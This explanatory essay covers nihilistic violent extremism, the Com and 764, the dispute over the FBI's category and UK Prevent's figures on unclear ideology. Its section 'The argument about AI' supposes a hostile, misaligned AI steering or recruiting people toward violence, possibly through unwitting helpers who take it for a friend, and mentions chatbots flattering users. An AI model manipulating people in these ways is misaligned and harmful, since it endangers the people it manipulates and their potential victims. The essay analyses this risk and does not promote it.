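# Nihilistic violent extremism, 764 and the Com: could a hostile AI recruit people who want destruction but have no cause?

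## 764, the Com and the question about AI

Since March 2025, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and federal prosecutors have used the category "nihilistic violent extremism" (NVE) for crimes they attribute mainly to hatred of society and a wish to see it collapse. The term often appears alongside two names, the Com and 764. The Com, short for "the Community", is a loose international online network of mostly young people who take part in hacking, extortion and offline violence. 764 is a group within the Com whose members coerce children over the internet into sexual acts and self-harm, record the acts, and use the recordings to gain rank. Many members are teenagers, and some entered these groups as victims before hurting others.

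Understanding these networks is most urgent for police and child-protection workers, but it is also relevant to a question about artificial intelligence. The founder of 764 was a fifteen-year-old in Texas who got people to injure themselves on camera with little more than a chat account. An AI system that holds long conversations with strangers might be able to do the same, and one hostile to people might have some use for followers who already want destruction.

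### How the Com grew out of cybercrime

The Com has no single founder and no membership list. The FBI (2025) estimates that thousands of people identify as current or recent members, typically aged 11 to 25. According to *Understanding the Relationship Between 764 And The Com Network*, an undated explainer by two Canadian writers, the Com began as a cluster of chat servers and accounts where people traded techniques for fraud, computer intrusion and SIM swapping (taking over someone's phone number to get into accounts linked to it). Participants wanted both money and reputation, and they documented their crimes to brag about them.

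Theft also made the members targets for one another. In a notice on the hacking side of the Com, the FBI says that members measure standing by skill and account balance. They show each other their profits from stolen cryptocurrency, which sometimes exceed millions of dollars, and those who boast are often then robbed themselves. Feuds followed, and members carried them offline. They published each other's private details (doxxing) and made false emergency calls that sent armed police to a rival's door (swatting). Some paid other people to attack. The FBI (2025) traces the Com's offline branch to these quarrels among SIM swappers, and reports that it has since become a market in which groups post a price for each kind of act, from throwing a brick through a window to a shooting.

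The pandemic years brought in different people. As the cybercrime side expanded, it took in groups that shared footage of gore, networks that exploited children, and clusters of users who pressured minors into self-harm. The FBI now distinguishes three branches:

- Hacker Com, whose members steal cryptocurrency and break into computer systems. Researchers link the intrusion crew Scattered Spider to this branch.
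- Extortion Com, whose members exploit children, typically girls, through threats.
- IRL Com, for "in real life", whose members commit or sell physical violence.

Some researchers call them the cyber, sextortion and offline branches instead. People move between them easily. The FBI describes members who start in the offline branch, befriend hackers, learn their skills and then work in both branches, and others who use money from hacking to fund extortion. So violence in the Com has at least two sources, a market in hired attacks and a culture of cruelty for show, and we may learn very little about the culture by studying how the market works.

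### CVLT, Greggy's Cult and Bradley Cadenhead

764 took its methods from two older groups. One was CVLT, pronounced "cult", which operated from at least 2019 to 2022, according to the US Department of Justice's *Four Members of Online Neo-Nazi Group that Exploited Minors Charged* (2025). Prosecutors alleged that its members professed neo-Nazism, nihilism and pedophilia, sought out children with mental health problems or a history of sexual abuse, and victimized at least 16 minors around the world.

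In October 2026 a Paris jury found Rohan Rane, one of CVLT's leaders, guilty of sexual extortion and acts of torture against a minor. He received 20 years, the maximum, according to the Associated Press' *Indian man sentenced in Paris over a global Discord ring* (2026). Another leader, Kaleb Merritt, a Texan, pleaded guilty. According to the Department of Justice's summary of his plea agreement, the purpose of the abuse was to create "an army of sadist followers". This suggests that CVLT's leaders saw at least some of the children they abused as future abusers, in which case victim and recruit could be the same person.

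Greggy's Cult worked in much the same way on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. In December 2025 US prosecutors charged five alleged leaders, aged 22 to 29, over alleged conduct between January 2020 and January 2021. According to the Department of Justice's *Five Members of “Greggy’s Cult” Charged with Sexually Exploiting Children*, the group predated 764, and prominent members of 764 had also belonged to it.

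Bradley Cadenhead passed through both groups. He had dropped out of school in Stephenville, Texas, and at fifteen he set up his own Discord server, which he named 764 after the first three digits of his ZIP code. *Understanding the Relationship Between 764 And The Com Network* dates the server to 2020, while other accounts date it to 2021. The dates prosecutors give for the two older groups are consistent with either year.

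According to court records cited in the same explainer, 764 at first banned images of child or animal abuse and allowed torture footage only if it showed adults. This changed when Cadenhead began dealing with members of Greggy's Cult, which had drawn press coverage for making people hurt themselves on camera. He told the authorities that he tried to copy its tactics because he wanted more attention and "clout", the members' word for standing. He began to extort people and spread images of child abuse. The order of events is slightly uncertain, because his lawyer said he was in Greggy's Cult before he was in CVLT, and so before 764 existed. In either case, he learned the tactics from people he had met online.

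Police arrested Cadenhead in August 2021. In May 2023 he pleaded guilty to nine counts of possessing child sexual abuse material with intent to promote it, and a Texas judge sentenced him to 80 years. He appealed but then asked to end the appeal, and the 11th Court of Appeals granted his request in *Bradley Chance Cadenhead v. the State of Texas* (2023). His conviction was not for a terrorism offense, and the NVE category first appeared in court filings almost two years later.

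764 continued after his arrest. Quarrels between its leaders and members broke it up for a while in 2022, and the people who left founded new groups, including Harm Nation and Kaskar. Hundreds of imitators have since adopted its imagery. *Fury and Void* (Mehra and Hartgers, 2025), a policy brief for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, describes a decentralized network that seems to consist partly of cells, each with its own hierarchy. In April 2025 US authorities arrested two alleged leaders, one living in Greece and the other in North Carolina. By that December the FBI had more than 350 investigations under way into 764 and other NVE groups, according to *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025), a report from NCITE, a US counterterrorism research center. Canada had by then become the first country to list 764 as a terrorist entity.

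### Why 764, the Com and NVE are three different things

Journalists and prosecutors often use "764" and "the Com" interchangeably. To separate them, *Understanding the Relationship Between 764 And The Com Network* compares the Com to an ice hockey league, its three branches to divisions, and 764 to one team, the most famous. Unlike a hockey player, a member of the Com can belong to several groups at once and may own a few of them.

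NVE doesn't fit into that scheme because it describes a motive. The FBI lists the usual motives for crime in the Com as financial gain, retaliation, ideology, sexual gratification and notoriety. Hatred of society isn't on the list, unless it counts as ideology. A boy in the Com who steals cryptocurrency for the money may have no wish to see society collapse. Someone in 764 may want sexual gratification or be obeying orders under blackmail. A lone attacker who hates the world could fit the NVE category without ever having met anyone from 764 or the Com.

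Researchers also disagree about whether 764 itself has a cause. According to Mehra and Hartgers, some analysts report that members have clearly adopted neo-Nazi views and hope to hasten society's collapse so that another order can follow. Others think members have borrowed little more than the symbols and rhetoric.

For the question about AI, this means that counting the members of the Com, or even of 764, can't show how many people want destruction without a cause. The Com has thousands of members, but the number who want this could be far smaller, and presumably some people outside the Com want it too.

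### The argument about AI

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. An aim here is an outcome that the system's actions reliably push toward, and the word does not imply feelings or malice. Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their aims line by line. They repeatedly adjust a system so that its output scores better by some measure, and the resulting tendencies may differ from the ones they wanted. Misalignment can be minor, as when a chatbot flatters its users because flattery earned good ratings in training. Below, "hostile AI" means a system whose aims conflict with human survival or with human control over AI. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write threats is a different case, since the aims are the criminal's own.

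Steering means getting a person to carry out an act that someone else chose, whether or not the person knows who chose it or why. When a member of 764 tells a frightened child to do something and the child does it, the member has steered the child. Helping someone who asks for help with their own plan is not steering, however bad the result.

With those two terms in place, the argument that a hostile AI could recruit from this population has four premises:

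1. People who want destruction without a cause exist in some number, and a stranger can reach them online.
2. A stranger can steer them.
3. An AI can be that stranger.
4. Such recruits would be worth more to a hostile AI than the exposure they bring.

The argument needs all four premises to be true, so it can be unlikely even if each premise seems likely. For illustration, if a reader gives each premise a 70 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent.

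The history of 764 supports premise 2 less strongly than it first appears to. Its members do steer people they know only online, but many of those people are children under threat, who want the threat to stop and have no particular wish to destroy anything. The premise is about people who do want destruction, and whether they take direction is a separate question. Contempt for everyone might make a person easy to direct at a target, but it might equally make him bad at following orders.

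Premise 3 is initially somewhat plausible because much of the contact in these networks consists of messages between people who use false names, and an AI can write such messages. 764 holds people through blackmail, a feeling of belonging, and an audience of peers whose approval matters to them. An AI could make threats or offer company in text, but it is much less obvious that its approval would matter in the same way, particularly to someone who knew it was an AI.

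The fourth premise weighs the benefits of recruiting such people against the drawbacks, and it is the one furthest from anything investigators have observed. People who record their crimes and show them around attract police, and the Com's members regularly turn on each other. A hostile AI might do better with ordinary people who took it for an employer or a friend. People who didn't know what the AI was or what it was after would have less to give away than knowing allies, who could betray it. Even if the fourth premise is false, the first three could still be true and dangerous. For example, an ordinary chatbot with no hostile aims might steer a user toward violence by accident.

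Almost no research addresses the argument as a whole, so the evidence for each premise comes from work done for other purposes. Prosecutors built their cases on 764 to convict particular defendants, and extremism researchers have mostly studied how to classify such offenders and protect children from them. Psychologists and AI developers have tested whether chatbots can change people's minds, usually on subjects far removed from violence and with volunteers who had no wish to hurt anyone. Research on hostile AI has concentrated on what a system might do by itself. The records on people in these networks also have large gaps. Arrest figures leave out everyone the police have not caught, and courts often seal the files when the defendant is a minor, as defendants from these networks often are.

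## Nihilistic violent extremism as a category

The FBI counts nihilistic violent extremists (NVEs) as one type of domestic violent extremist. US agencies use that broader term for people who live and operate mainly in the United States and use unlawful violence to further political or social goals, without direction or inspiration from a foreign terrorist group or government. *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing* (Clifford, 2026) quotes the full NVE definition, which adds conditions about motive. It covers people who commit crimes "in furtherance of political, social, or religious goals" when those goals come mainly from "a hatred of society at large" and a wish to make society collapse through "indiscriminate chaos, destruction, and social instability".

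Critics have objected to each of these conditions. Their objections matter for premise 1, which concerns people who want destruction but have no cause. If the category also includes people who have a cause, we can't tell from official figures on it how many people fit premise 1.

### The three conditions

Extremists differ from other violent criminals in having political, social or religious goals. A nihilist, in the usual dictionary sense, believes that life has no purpose and that no values hold. Clifford, a threat analyst at the security company Recorded Future, argues that such a person would have no such goals, so the term "nihilistic violent extremism" contradicts itself. One way to avoid the contradiction is to treat the collapse of society as the goal. The category would then include someone who wanted to see everything destroyed, but not a school shooter who only wanted to be famous.

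Analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which tracks extremist attacks, think most offenders of this type are closer to school shooters. In Just Security's *Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence*, they write that perpetrators most often want to hurt a certain number of people or become notorious online, and that neither is an attempt at political or social change. They therefore prefer the term "nihilistic violence", without "extremism".

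They also think that hatred of society is a poor way to identify nihilistic extremists, since most extremists hate society. White supremacists hate it for being multicultural, and jihadists hate it for tolerating many religions. The word "primarily" in the definition may help a little, because it suggests that hatred of everyone has to outweigh hatred of a particular enemy. But an investigator applying it has to rank a teenager's motives from chat logs and manifestos that the teenager may have written to shock people.

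The wish for collapse has a similar weakness. White supremacists and jihadists have both adopted accelerationism, the strategy of trying to hasten society's collapse, but they usually want something to come afterward. The FBI definition doesn't depend on what a person wants afterward, so it can cover both a neo-Nazi who hopes to build a white state after the collapse and a boy who has no goal beyond it.

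### From the Casap warrant to the terrorist lists

The term entered court papers in March 2025, when a federal officer applied for a search warrant concerning Nikita Casap, a Wisconsin teenager who had been active on Terrorgram, a white supremacist network on the messaging service Telegram. Casap did have plans for what would follow the violence. According to investigators, he killed his mother and stepfather as part of a larger plot to assassinate President Trump, start a revolution and "save the white race".

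Sherman (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, traces the label from this warrant to a handful of Justice Department announcements. In April 2025 the department called 764 an NVE network and said it had "accelerationist goals," including the downfall of the US government. Several weeks later the FBI used the term for a 14-year-old from Oregon whom it accused of planning a bombing and mass shooting at a mall in Washington State. The teenager's lawyer said the plans appeared in a chat connected to 764, which the teenager had joined after being bullied at school.

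The State Department's *Terrorist Designations of The Terrorgram Collective and Three Leaders* had already sanctioned the Terrorgram network in January 2025 for racially or ethnically motivated violent extremism. The network and one of its users therefore have different labels, even though the user's stated aim was racial.

Counterterrorism officials abroad have also adopted the term, but the foreign terrorist listings are based on other grounds. Canada listed 764 under its Criminal Code in December 2025. In the same month, New Zealand listed the Order of Nine Angles (O9A), a neo-Nazi occult movement, and described 764 as one of O9A's local cells. Under both countries' laws, officials look for a political, religious or ideological motive, and many researchers doubt that 764 has one.

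The United States had not listed 764 in a similar way when NCITE published its report that December, and there is no public sign that it has since. A listing would freeze the group's US assets, and anyone who gave it money or services could face civil or criminal action. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described these effects when the State Department listed groups it calls far-left in August 2026. According to NCITE, prosecutors have fewer charges to choose from without a listing. NVE isn't a crime in itself, so they charge 764 members with offenses such as racketeering and child exploitation, and no jury has to decide whether a defendant meets the FBI's definition of NVE.

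### What the official counts measure

In September 2025 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bureau had 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations, "a large chunk of which are nihilistic violent extremism". He didn't say how large the chunk was. Some accounts, including Terrorist Threat Tracker's *Terror Plots Surge to 640 in 2025* (2026), mistakenly attribute all 1,700 to NVE. Patel also cited a 300 percent increase in cases opened, according to Phillips (2025), in *FBI’s Patel confirms 1,700 domestic terrorism cases being investigated*, but it is unclear which kinds of case he was comparing.

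The counts specific to 764 are much smaller. The FBI had more than 250 investigations into the network in May 2025, according to ABC News' *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'* (2025). The December total of more than 350 also included other NVE groups. In February 2026 the FBI's Boston office said that over 350 people with ties to 764 and similar networks were under investigation, in a notice that the local news site Franklin County Now reprinted. The FBI doesn't seem to have published a newer figure for these networks alone.

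Christopher Raia, the FBI's deputy director, told a House committee on November 18, 2026 that the bureau had more than 1,474 pending NVE cases, an increase of about 85 percent this year, according to the Indian news agency IANS (2026). If the increase refers to pending cases, the year began with about 800 of them (1,474 ÷ 1.85), more than twice the December total of 350. The bureau may count cases, investigations and suspects differently, or more than half of its NVE cases may concern people with no tie to a named group. An investigation reflects only suspicion, and some of these may end without charges.

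Patel has also publicized a 490 percent rise in NVE arrests in the 2025 fiscal year. The Daily Wire's *FBI Sees Dramatic Increase In Arrests Of ‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’* first reported the number and described it as almost fivefold, though a 490 percent rise means nearly six times as many arrests. That fiscal year ran from October 2024 to September 2025, and the NVE label first appeared in court papers about halfway through it. To make the comparison, someone at the FBI had to decide which arrests from the year before would have qualified.

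Arrests related to 764 rose far less over the year, by 20 percent according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI sees dramatic rise in ‘nihilistic violent extremism’ arrests this year*, or by over 30 percent according to Patel in video remarks that PolitiQuote transcribed. Yet The Daily Wire reported that most NVE arrests involved 764. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the FBI began applying the NVE label to cases it had not covered before. For example, if the FBI made 100 NVE arrests in fiscal 2025, at least 51 were related to 764. Given rises of 490 percent in NVE arrests and 20 percent in 764 arrests, the FBI would have made about 17 NVE arrests the year before but more than 40 related to 764, so it can't have counted most of those 764 arrests as NVE. If the two comparisons cover the same period, much of the 490 percent rise comes from agents using a new name for a kind of offender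 they were already arresting.

### Definitions that drop the goals

Some researchers who find the category useful define it differently. Marc-André Argentino, who has spent several years observing the Com from inside its online spaces, leaves political and social goals out of his definition. In *Beyond the Headlines*, he describes nihilistic violent extremists as people who engage in, encourage or glorify serious violence "for the sake of violence and chaos in and of itself". The consequences have "no clear end state", meaning that they want collapse but have no idea what should follow it.

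This definition is narrower than the FBI's because it leaves out neo-Nazis who want a white state, but wider because it includes people who only glorify violence and may have committed no crime. Argentino accepts that ideology is present, but says people often pick up extremist language after they enter these spaces and use it to justify what they already do out of grievance or a desire for status.

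He draws on court records, manifestos and more than 1,100 chat logs to identify nine recurring drivers, including sadism, self-destruction and admiration for earlier killers. He calls the framework experimental. He hasn't yet determined how many of the nine a person must show or which are strong indicators, so two careful analysts could apply it to the same person and disagree.

A newer version of this approach characterizes NVE by six elements:

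- Active participation in the "edgesphere", a set of extreme online subcultures that includes the Com.
- Status and belonging that people earn by producing and circulating harm.
- Behavior that stems from nihilism, hatred of humanity and anomie (a sense that shared norms have broken down).
- A mixture of different harms, with sadistic exploitation of people online at the center.
- Ideology in a minor role, more as a justification than as a reason to act.
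- No coherent strategic end state.

The last element allows a general urge to destroy and excludes only people who have a plan for what should replace the present order.

The six elements exclude some people whom the FBI's definition might include. For example, a solitary attacker who hated everyone but took no part in online subcultures would not meet the first element. The elements also give a large role to status, which is a different motive from wanting destruction. A boy who hurts people to gain rank may have no opinion about whether society should survive.

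### Should officials drop the term?

Clifford thinks they should. He has several reasons besides the contradiction in the name. The main one is that NVE groups very different offenders together because they use the same online spaces. The FBI has applied the term to neo-Nazis, hackers, extortionists and mass shooters, whose methods and aims have little in common.

In its Boston notice, the FBI answers that it looks at each case individually and acknowledges that not all participants in these networks have an NVE motive. Argentino also notes that some arrests in the Com involve only cybercrime or child exploitation. These replies defend the definition better than they defend official practice, because in the same notice the FBI attributes the motive to most of the suspects, and the Justice Department has applied the label to whole networks.

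Clifford's objection is harder to answer for the six-element version, because taking part in a shared online space is one of its criteria. Supporters of this version would say that the people in that space also share a system of rank, which explains their conduct better than any doctrine. That seems reasonable for someone in 764, but rank explains much less about a hacker who is there to make money. The supporters accept that such people often fall outside the category.

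Oren Segal of the Anti-Defamation League, addressing the contradiction in the name, told Sherman that attackers who seem to want chaos "are fairly described as nihilistic". This is a fair defense of the adjective, but it doesn't explain why such attackers count as extremists. Argentino removes the contradiction by taking goals out of the category, but the people he describes then don't meet the US definition of domestic violent extremism, which still requires goals. The ISD analysts' phrase, "nihilistic violence", avoids both problems. However, it gives counterterrorism agencies no obvious reason to take the lead, which may matter more to the FBI than consistency.

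Clifford also argues that the label gives members of 764 the notoriety they compete for. He reports seeing many of them brag that the authorities now rank them with the Islamic State or al-Qaeda, which fits what Cadenhead told investigators about wanting attention. The bragging shows that members enjoy the label, but not that the label has brought anyone into the network or made anyone more violent. Clifford himself says only that it has "arguably" had this effect.

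Despite this drawback, defenders of the category say it is useful to counterterrorism agencies. Ware (2025) argues in *A Terrorism of Vengeance* that authorities once dismissed these killings as meaningless, and that the term lets them treat the killings as an organized and sustained threat. He distinguishes two main forms: networks such as 764, and the "true crime community", an online fan culture that celebrates school shooters. He compares both with school shooters generally and with incels, men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners. The offenders tend to be young, with mixed and inconsistent ideologies. Many are suicidal, and they often choose schools as targets. If the comparison is right, suicide prevention might stop some of these attacks, which would give the category a practical use.

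Clifford would object that counterterrorism is the wrong tool for child extortion, whatever its merits for school shootings. At the November hearing, Raia described a dedicated FBI unit that partly addresses this objection by bringing together specialists in counterterrorism and in crimes against children. In *Pre-Teen Terrorists*, the journalist Ken Klippenstein asks whether it makes sense to call the abuse terrorism when minors commit much of it, including some whom the groups had victimized first. Ware hopes that a separate category might encourage approaches that rely less on prison. He is less sure about the label itself, and concedes that there are serious questions about whether violence with mainly personal motives is terrorism at all.

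Klippenstein's objection is political. *Trump Agencies Fight War on Nihilism* calls the term a euphemism that the Trump administration wanted in order to shift attention away from right-wing and white nationalist violence. Ware had already responded to this charge in Just Security in May 2025, calling it overstated because the terminology was probably years in the making. A preliminary NCITE review had found more than two dozen arrests over the previous few years that would fit the category. As early as 2020, Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, had described extremists with a "salad bar of ideologies" who were really interested in the violence.

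This history makes it unlikely that officials invented the category for political reasons, but they could still use it politically. Ware acknowledged to Sherman that prosecutors or a politicized FBI might use the label to obscure, or even excuse, the influence of white supremacy. The label could also distort statistics, because each time officials reclassify a white supremacist as nihilistic, the count of racially motivated extremists falls with no change in the violence. In July 2026 the State Department said that far-left terrorism accounted for more US attacks and plots than any other ideological category, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. It is unknown whether any reclassified cases affected that comparison, but such comparisons depend on how officials classify people like Casap.

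### Four hard cases

Casap fits poorly in the category his case introduced. The document on his phone set out a racial aim and a political plan, so he had an end state in mind, which excludes him under Argentino's definition. The FBI definition covers him only if hatred of society in general outweighed that aim. Some practitioners defend the classification by citing his affiliation with O9A. The ISD analysts reply that O9A has its own ideology, in which collapse leads to a "cleansed" social order, and that its followers have a long history of white supremacist violence. The analysts seem to be right, based on the evidence investigators have quoted.

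A 764 extortionist presents the opposite problem, because he has no evident goal. Alexis Chavez was 19 when a court sentenced him to 40 years in prison for racketeering and the sexual exploitation of children. The Justice Department's *Nihilistic Violent Extremist Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison in San Antonio* describes him as a leader of 8884, a network related to 764, and says that its members share accelerationist goals. The Miami Herald quoted John Eisenberg, the assistant attorney general for national security, as saying that such groups "ultimately seek nothing less than the destruction of our society". Clifford finds little evidence for this, and writes that most academic studies of 764 attribute its members' behavior to a fascination with violence, sexual gratification and the pursuit of clout.

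Chavez's conviction doesn't settle the disagreement, because prosecutors can prove the offenses he pleaded guilty to without showing any hatred of society. If he wanted only sexual gratification or rank, he falls outside the FBI definition, however cruel his crimes were. He could still qualify under the six elements, since status is one of them, but only if his conduct also came from something like nihilism or hatred of humanity.

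The FBI also classes No Lives Matter, another group in the Com, as NVE. Clifford would move it to the racially motivated category because its members openly hold neo-Nazi accelerationist views. He points out that the group publicly broke with 764 in 2024 and accused it of neglecting accelerationist ideology in favor of Satanism and pedophilia. Argentino acknowledges the neo-Nazi and occult material but thinks clout is the real motive.

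The break with 764 is good evidence for Clifford's view, since people who used doctrine only for show would have little reason to quarrel over it. It isn't conclusive, because groups in the Com compete for status, and accusing a rival of impurity is one way to compete. Some members could also be committed neo-Nazis while others joined for the violence, in which case no single label would fit the group.

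The last case, the May 18, 2026 shooting at the Islamic Center of San Diego, is easier. Several news organizations, citing law enforcement and counterterrorism analysts, linked it to NVE. Clifford examined the 75-page manifesto that the two attackers are thought to have written. It mentions nihilism once, as a feature of modern society to fight against. Both authors call themselves neo-Nazi accelerationists, and they named their group after another neo-Nazi accelerationist. The manifesto's only reference to any group the FBI classes as NVE is a passing mention of "true crime" near the end. A mosque is also an odd target for someone whose hatred is indiscriminate. If the manifesto is genuine, the attackers had a cause, and the NVE label obscured it.

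Writers who accept the category can still disagree about examples. Ware calls the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, perhaps the purest nihilistic attack so far. The ISD analysts classify it as ideological because the bomber believed that life is suffering and that creating more life is wrong. In posts that analysts attribute to him, he also called nihilists "sociopathic".

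### How many people want destruction without a cause?

We can't answer this from the FBI's 1,474 cases, because the FBI has published no breakdown by motive. If officials classify other people as they classified Casap, the total includes some who want a particular kind of society to follow the collapse. It probably also includes people like Chavez, who may have wanted rank or sexual gratification. Premise 1 requires people who belong to neither group.

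Existing counts give a rough lower limit on the number of nihilistic attacks. The ISD analysts identified at least eight acts of mass violence in the United States in 2024 that were linked to nihilistic subcultures. Those acts killed twice as many people as attacks by ideological extremists. The analysts also found more than a dozen school shootings or foiled plots in an 18-month period that were linked to the true crime community. For 2025, ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) lists 74 attacks and plots in which 50 people died. ISD could connect only 35 of them to either an extremist ideology or a nihilistic subculture. The motive was unknown or unclear in about half of the incidents, so the true number of nihilistic attacks could be somewhat higher.

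Not everyone in these counts wanted destruction for its own sake. A 16-year-old in Finland who stabbed several girls at his school apparently wrote that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting". A 15-year-old girl in Wisconsin comes closer to wanting destruction for its own sake. In December 2024 she killed two people at her school and then herself, leaving a manifesto that called humanity "filth" and gave personal and emotional reasons but no political ones. She had also taken part in online communities that glorified mass shooters, where a stranger could have contacted her.

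So the people premise 1 describes exist, and at least some of them can be reached online. Probably dozens are known to have attacked or planned to attack in the United States, but nobody has counted those who share the wish and never act on it. These people differ from the members of 764 on whom police have the most evidence. A school shooter often expects to die in the attack, whereas an extortionist wants to stay alive and enjoy his reputation, so methods that work on one may fail on the other.

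## Mixed, unclear and unstable ideology

British officials had to deal with extremists who lacked a clear cause before the FBI created its category. Prevent, the British government's early-intervention program, deals mostly with people who have committed no crime, while the FBI applies its label to people it suspects of crimes. A 2015 law requires public bodies such as schools, hospitals, councils and police forces to refer anyone they think may be susceptible to radicalization to Prevent. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, publishes the number of referrals in England and Wales for each type of belief. For years it put many referrals that fitted no single type under "mixed, unstable or unclear" ideology, or MUU.

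The label matters for premise 2, the claim that a stranger can steer people who want destruction, because someone whose beliefs are loose or keep changing might easily take up new ones from a stranger. This inference is stronger for some people than for others, since MUU covers very different states of mind.

### Four conditions under one label

Americans have their own versions of the term. Christopher Wray's remark about a "salad bar of ideologies" gave rise to "salad bar extremism". In *Composite Violent Extremism*, Gartenstein-Ross, Zammit and colleagues (2023) proposed a more formal name for attackers who don't fit the traditional categories of terrorism. Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, quoted in NCJA's *Texas outlet mall killings may reflect salad bar extremism*, says people have traditionally thought of terrorism as "largely nested within a single ideology". In testimony to Congress, Gartenstein-Ross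 (2025) named the British label and a 2019 US Department of Homeland Security strategy as two attempts by governments to accommodate ambiguous cases.

These terms cover at least four conditions. The Home Office's *User guide to* the Prevent statistics defines three of them:

- Several ideologies at once ("mixed"). A person may believe each part firmly and refuse to do anything that conflicts with one of them.
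- A vague ideology ("unclear"). A person may hate a government or a group of people without any coherent doctrine about them.
- A changing ideology ("unstable"). A person shifts from one set of beliefs to another.
- No ideology. A person may be fascinated by violence, or want to be famous for it, with no cause at all. The British label has no word of its own for this, and officials long counted many such people under MUU anyway.

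The conclusion about steering best fits people with a changing ideology, because only they have shown that they can give up one cause and adopt another.

The four conditions are hard to tell apart in practice. Ethan Miller killed two people at a grocery store in Bend, Oregon, in August 2022. According to HSToday's *Composite Violent Extremism*, he had written that he hated "EVERYONE & EVERYTHING". His posts also showed racial hatred and extreme misogyny, and he railed against the police, religion, technology and the government's response to the coronavirus. Analysts could reasonably disagree about whether this was a mixture of ideologies or a general hatred with no ideology.

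Observers can also mistake an unfamiliar ideology for the absence of one. The FBI called the Palm Springs clinic bombing nihilistic, but the ISD analysts note in Just Security that other people share the bomber's objection to creating life, which is called efilism (from "life" spelled backwards). A stranger who wanted him to attack something else would have had to overcome his commitment to that doctrine.

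An unstable ideology is harder to detect than a mixed or unclear one because detecting change takes at least two observations. The Office for Students' *Managing unclear ideologies in Prevent-related cases* says that English universities and colleges struggle to identify an underlying ideology because of "ideology drift", or elements from several ideologies. These two problems can look the same in a single conversation, since a student who mentions two ideologies may have switched between them last month or held both for years.

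### How the Home Office redrew its categories

By the year ending March 2020, the mixed, unstable and unclear (MUU) category accounted for half of all referrals, according to Salford City Council's *Prevent*. The category also covered people who didn't have mixed beliefs. When the Home Office later split it up, the new headings included incels, people fixated on school massacres, and three groups with no clear ideology: those who still posed a terrorism risk, those who were vulnerable in some other way, and those to whom neither applied. Another heading, "Conflicted", kept the old definition of mixed, unstable and unclear.

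The Home Office changed the headings again when it introduced a new database in May 2024, so the current figures aren't directly comparable with older ones. People with mixed beliefs now come under "multiple ideologies (with no dominant ideology)". There is no heading for people who move from one ideology to another, so the published figures can't show how common this is.

The newest figures cover the year to September 2025. STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high* reports a record 10,293 referrals, concerning 9,957 people. The table compares these figures with those for the year to March 2025, which the Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025) describes in more detail. The two periods overlap by six months. "Adopted" means a Channel panel, a local group chaired by the council, decided to take on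 the case and offer the person voluntary support.

| Type of concern | Referrals, year to March 2025 | Share adopted | Referrals, year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ideology | 4,917 | 7% | 56% of the total |
| Extreme right-wing | 1,798 | 34% | 2,103 |
| Islamist | 870 | 26% | 860 |
| Fascination with extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks, no other ideology | 469 | 27% | 818 |
| Multiple ideologies, none dominant | 424 | 25% | 353 |
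| Incel | 66 | 32% | 95 |
| Left-wing | 21 | 29% | 32 |

Mixed belief is fairly rare, at about 3 percent of referrals in the newer period. Referrals for fascination with violence are growing fast, but probably partly because people have become more likely to make them. Between January and March 2025, when the trial of the Southport killer Axel Rudakubana was in the news, there were 279 such referrals, up from 82 in the previous three months. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) says the continuing rise probably reflects greater awareness of the risk.

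The largest group is also the hardest to interpret. The factsheet attributes the many referrals without an ideology to "an increasingly fragmented ideological landscape", in which people's positions may be less developed or fixed. But in the year to March 2025, officials identified neither an ideology nor any other susceptibility to radicalization in 3,009 cases, and panels adopted only 4 percent of those. This low rate suggests that many of these people may have been referred simply because they worried a teacher.

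However, panels may also see few of these cases because officials screen people out for lacking an ideology. The Children's Commissioner for England (2026) says that the system doesn't work for children who are "fixated on violence without a clear ideology". The Commissioner calculates that, among children referred in the year to March 2025, 86 percent of those without a clear ideology never reached a panel discussion, compared with 60 percent of those with one. These percentages don't show how many of the children were dangerous, so they are consistent with either explanation.

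Officials also draw the line in different places. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) found that the growing share of referrals without a clear, dominant ideology was bringing more borderline cases to the 159 panels and increasing the risk of inconsistent decisions. Rights and Security International's *RSI reveals that Prevent guidance on 'ideology' is missing* says the Home Office has given referrers specific guidance on only two types of concern, incels and fascination with violence. For everything else, teachers and health workers rely on general advice.

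### Axel Rudakubana

On July 29, 2024, Rudakubana, then 17, murdered three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in northwest England. He also tried to kill eight other children and two adults. Prevent had received three referrals about him. CBS News' *U.K. knife attack that killed 3 girls in Taylor Swift-themed dance class* describes concerns about his fixation on violence, including school shootings and mass-casualty attacks. Officials closed the case each time because they saw no clear evidence of an extremist ideology.

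Their reasoning had some basis in law. According to a statement in evidence to the Southport Inquiry, the British definition of terrorism requires the purpose of "advancing a political, religious, racial or ideological cause", but a prevention program must still have a broad scope because new movements and subcultures keep emerging. A boy who might commit a massacre for no cause was therefore outside the definition, but arguably still within Prevent's remit.

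Counter Terrorism Policing and the Home Office commissioned a review immediately after the attack and published it in February 2025. According to The MJ, a magazine for local government, the local Prevent team had concluded that Rudakubana was "not in danger of being radicalised". The review found that officials should have considered his obsession with extreme violence and the repeated referrals, even if he had no ideology. Shipley argues in The Spectator that the policy has to change if staff could comply with it and still fail this badly.

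*Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025), an independent review for the Home Secretary, agreed that no clear ideology had motivated the killings. In April 2026, the first-phase report of the public inquiry led by Sir Adrian Fulford, a retired judge, found that officials were unsure whether Prevent covered people like Rudakubana. Fulford called this uncertainty "a significant factor" but said that rejecting the first referral was still "simply the wrong decision" (quoted in Newswav, *Southport killer's parents 'bear considerable blame' for 'preventable' attack, damning report finds*).

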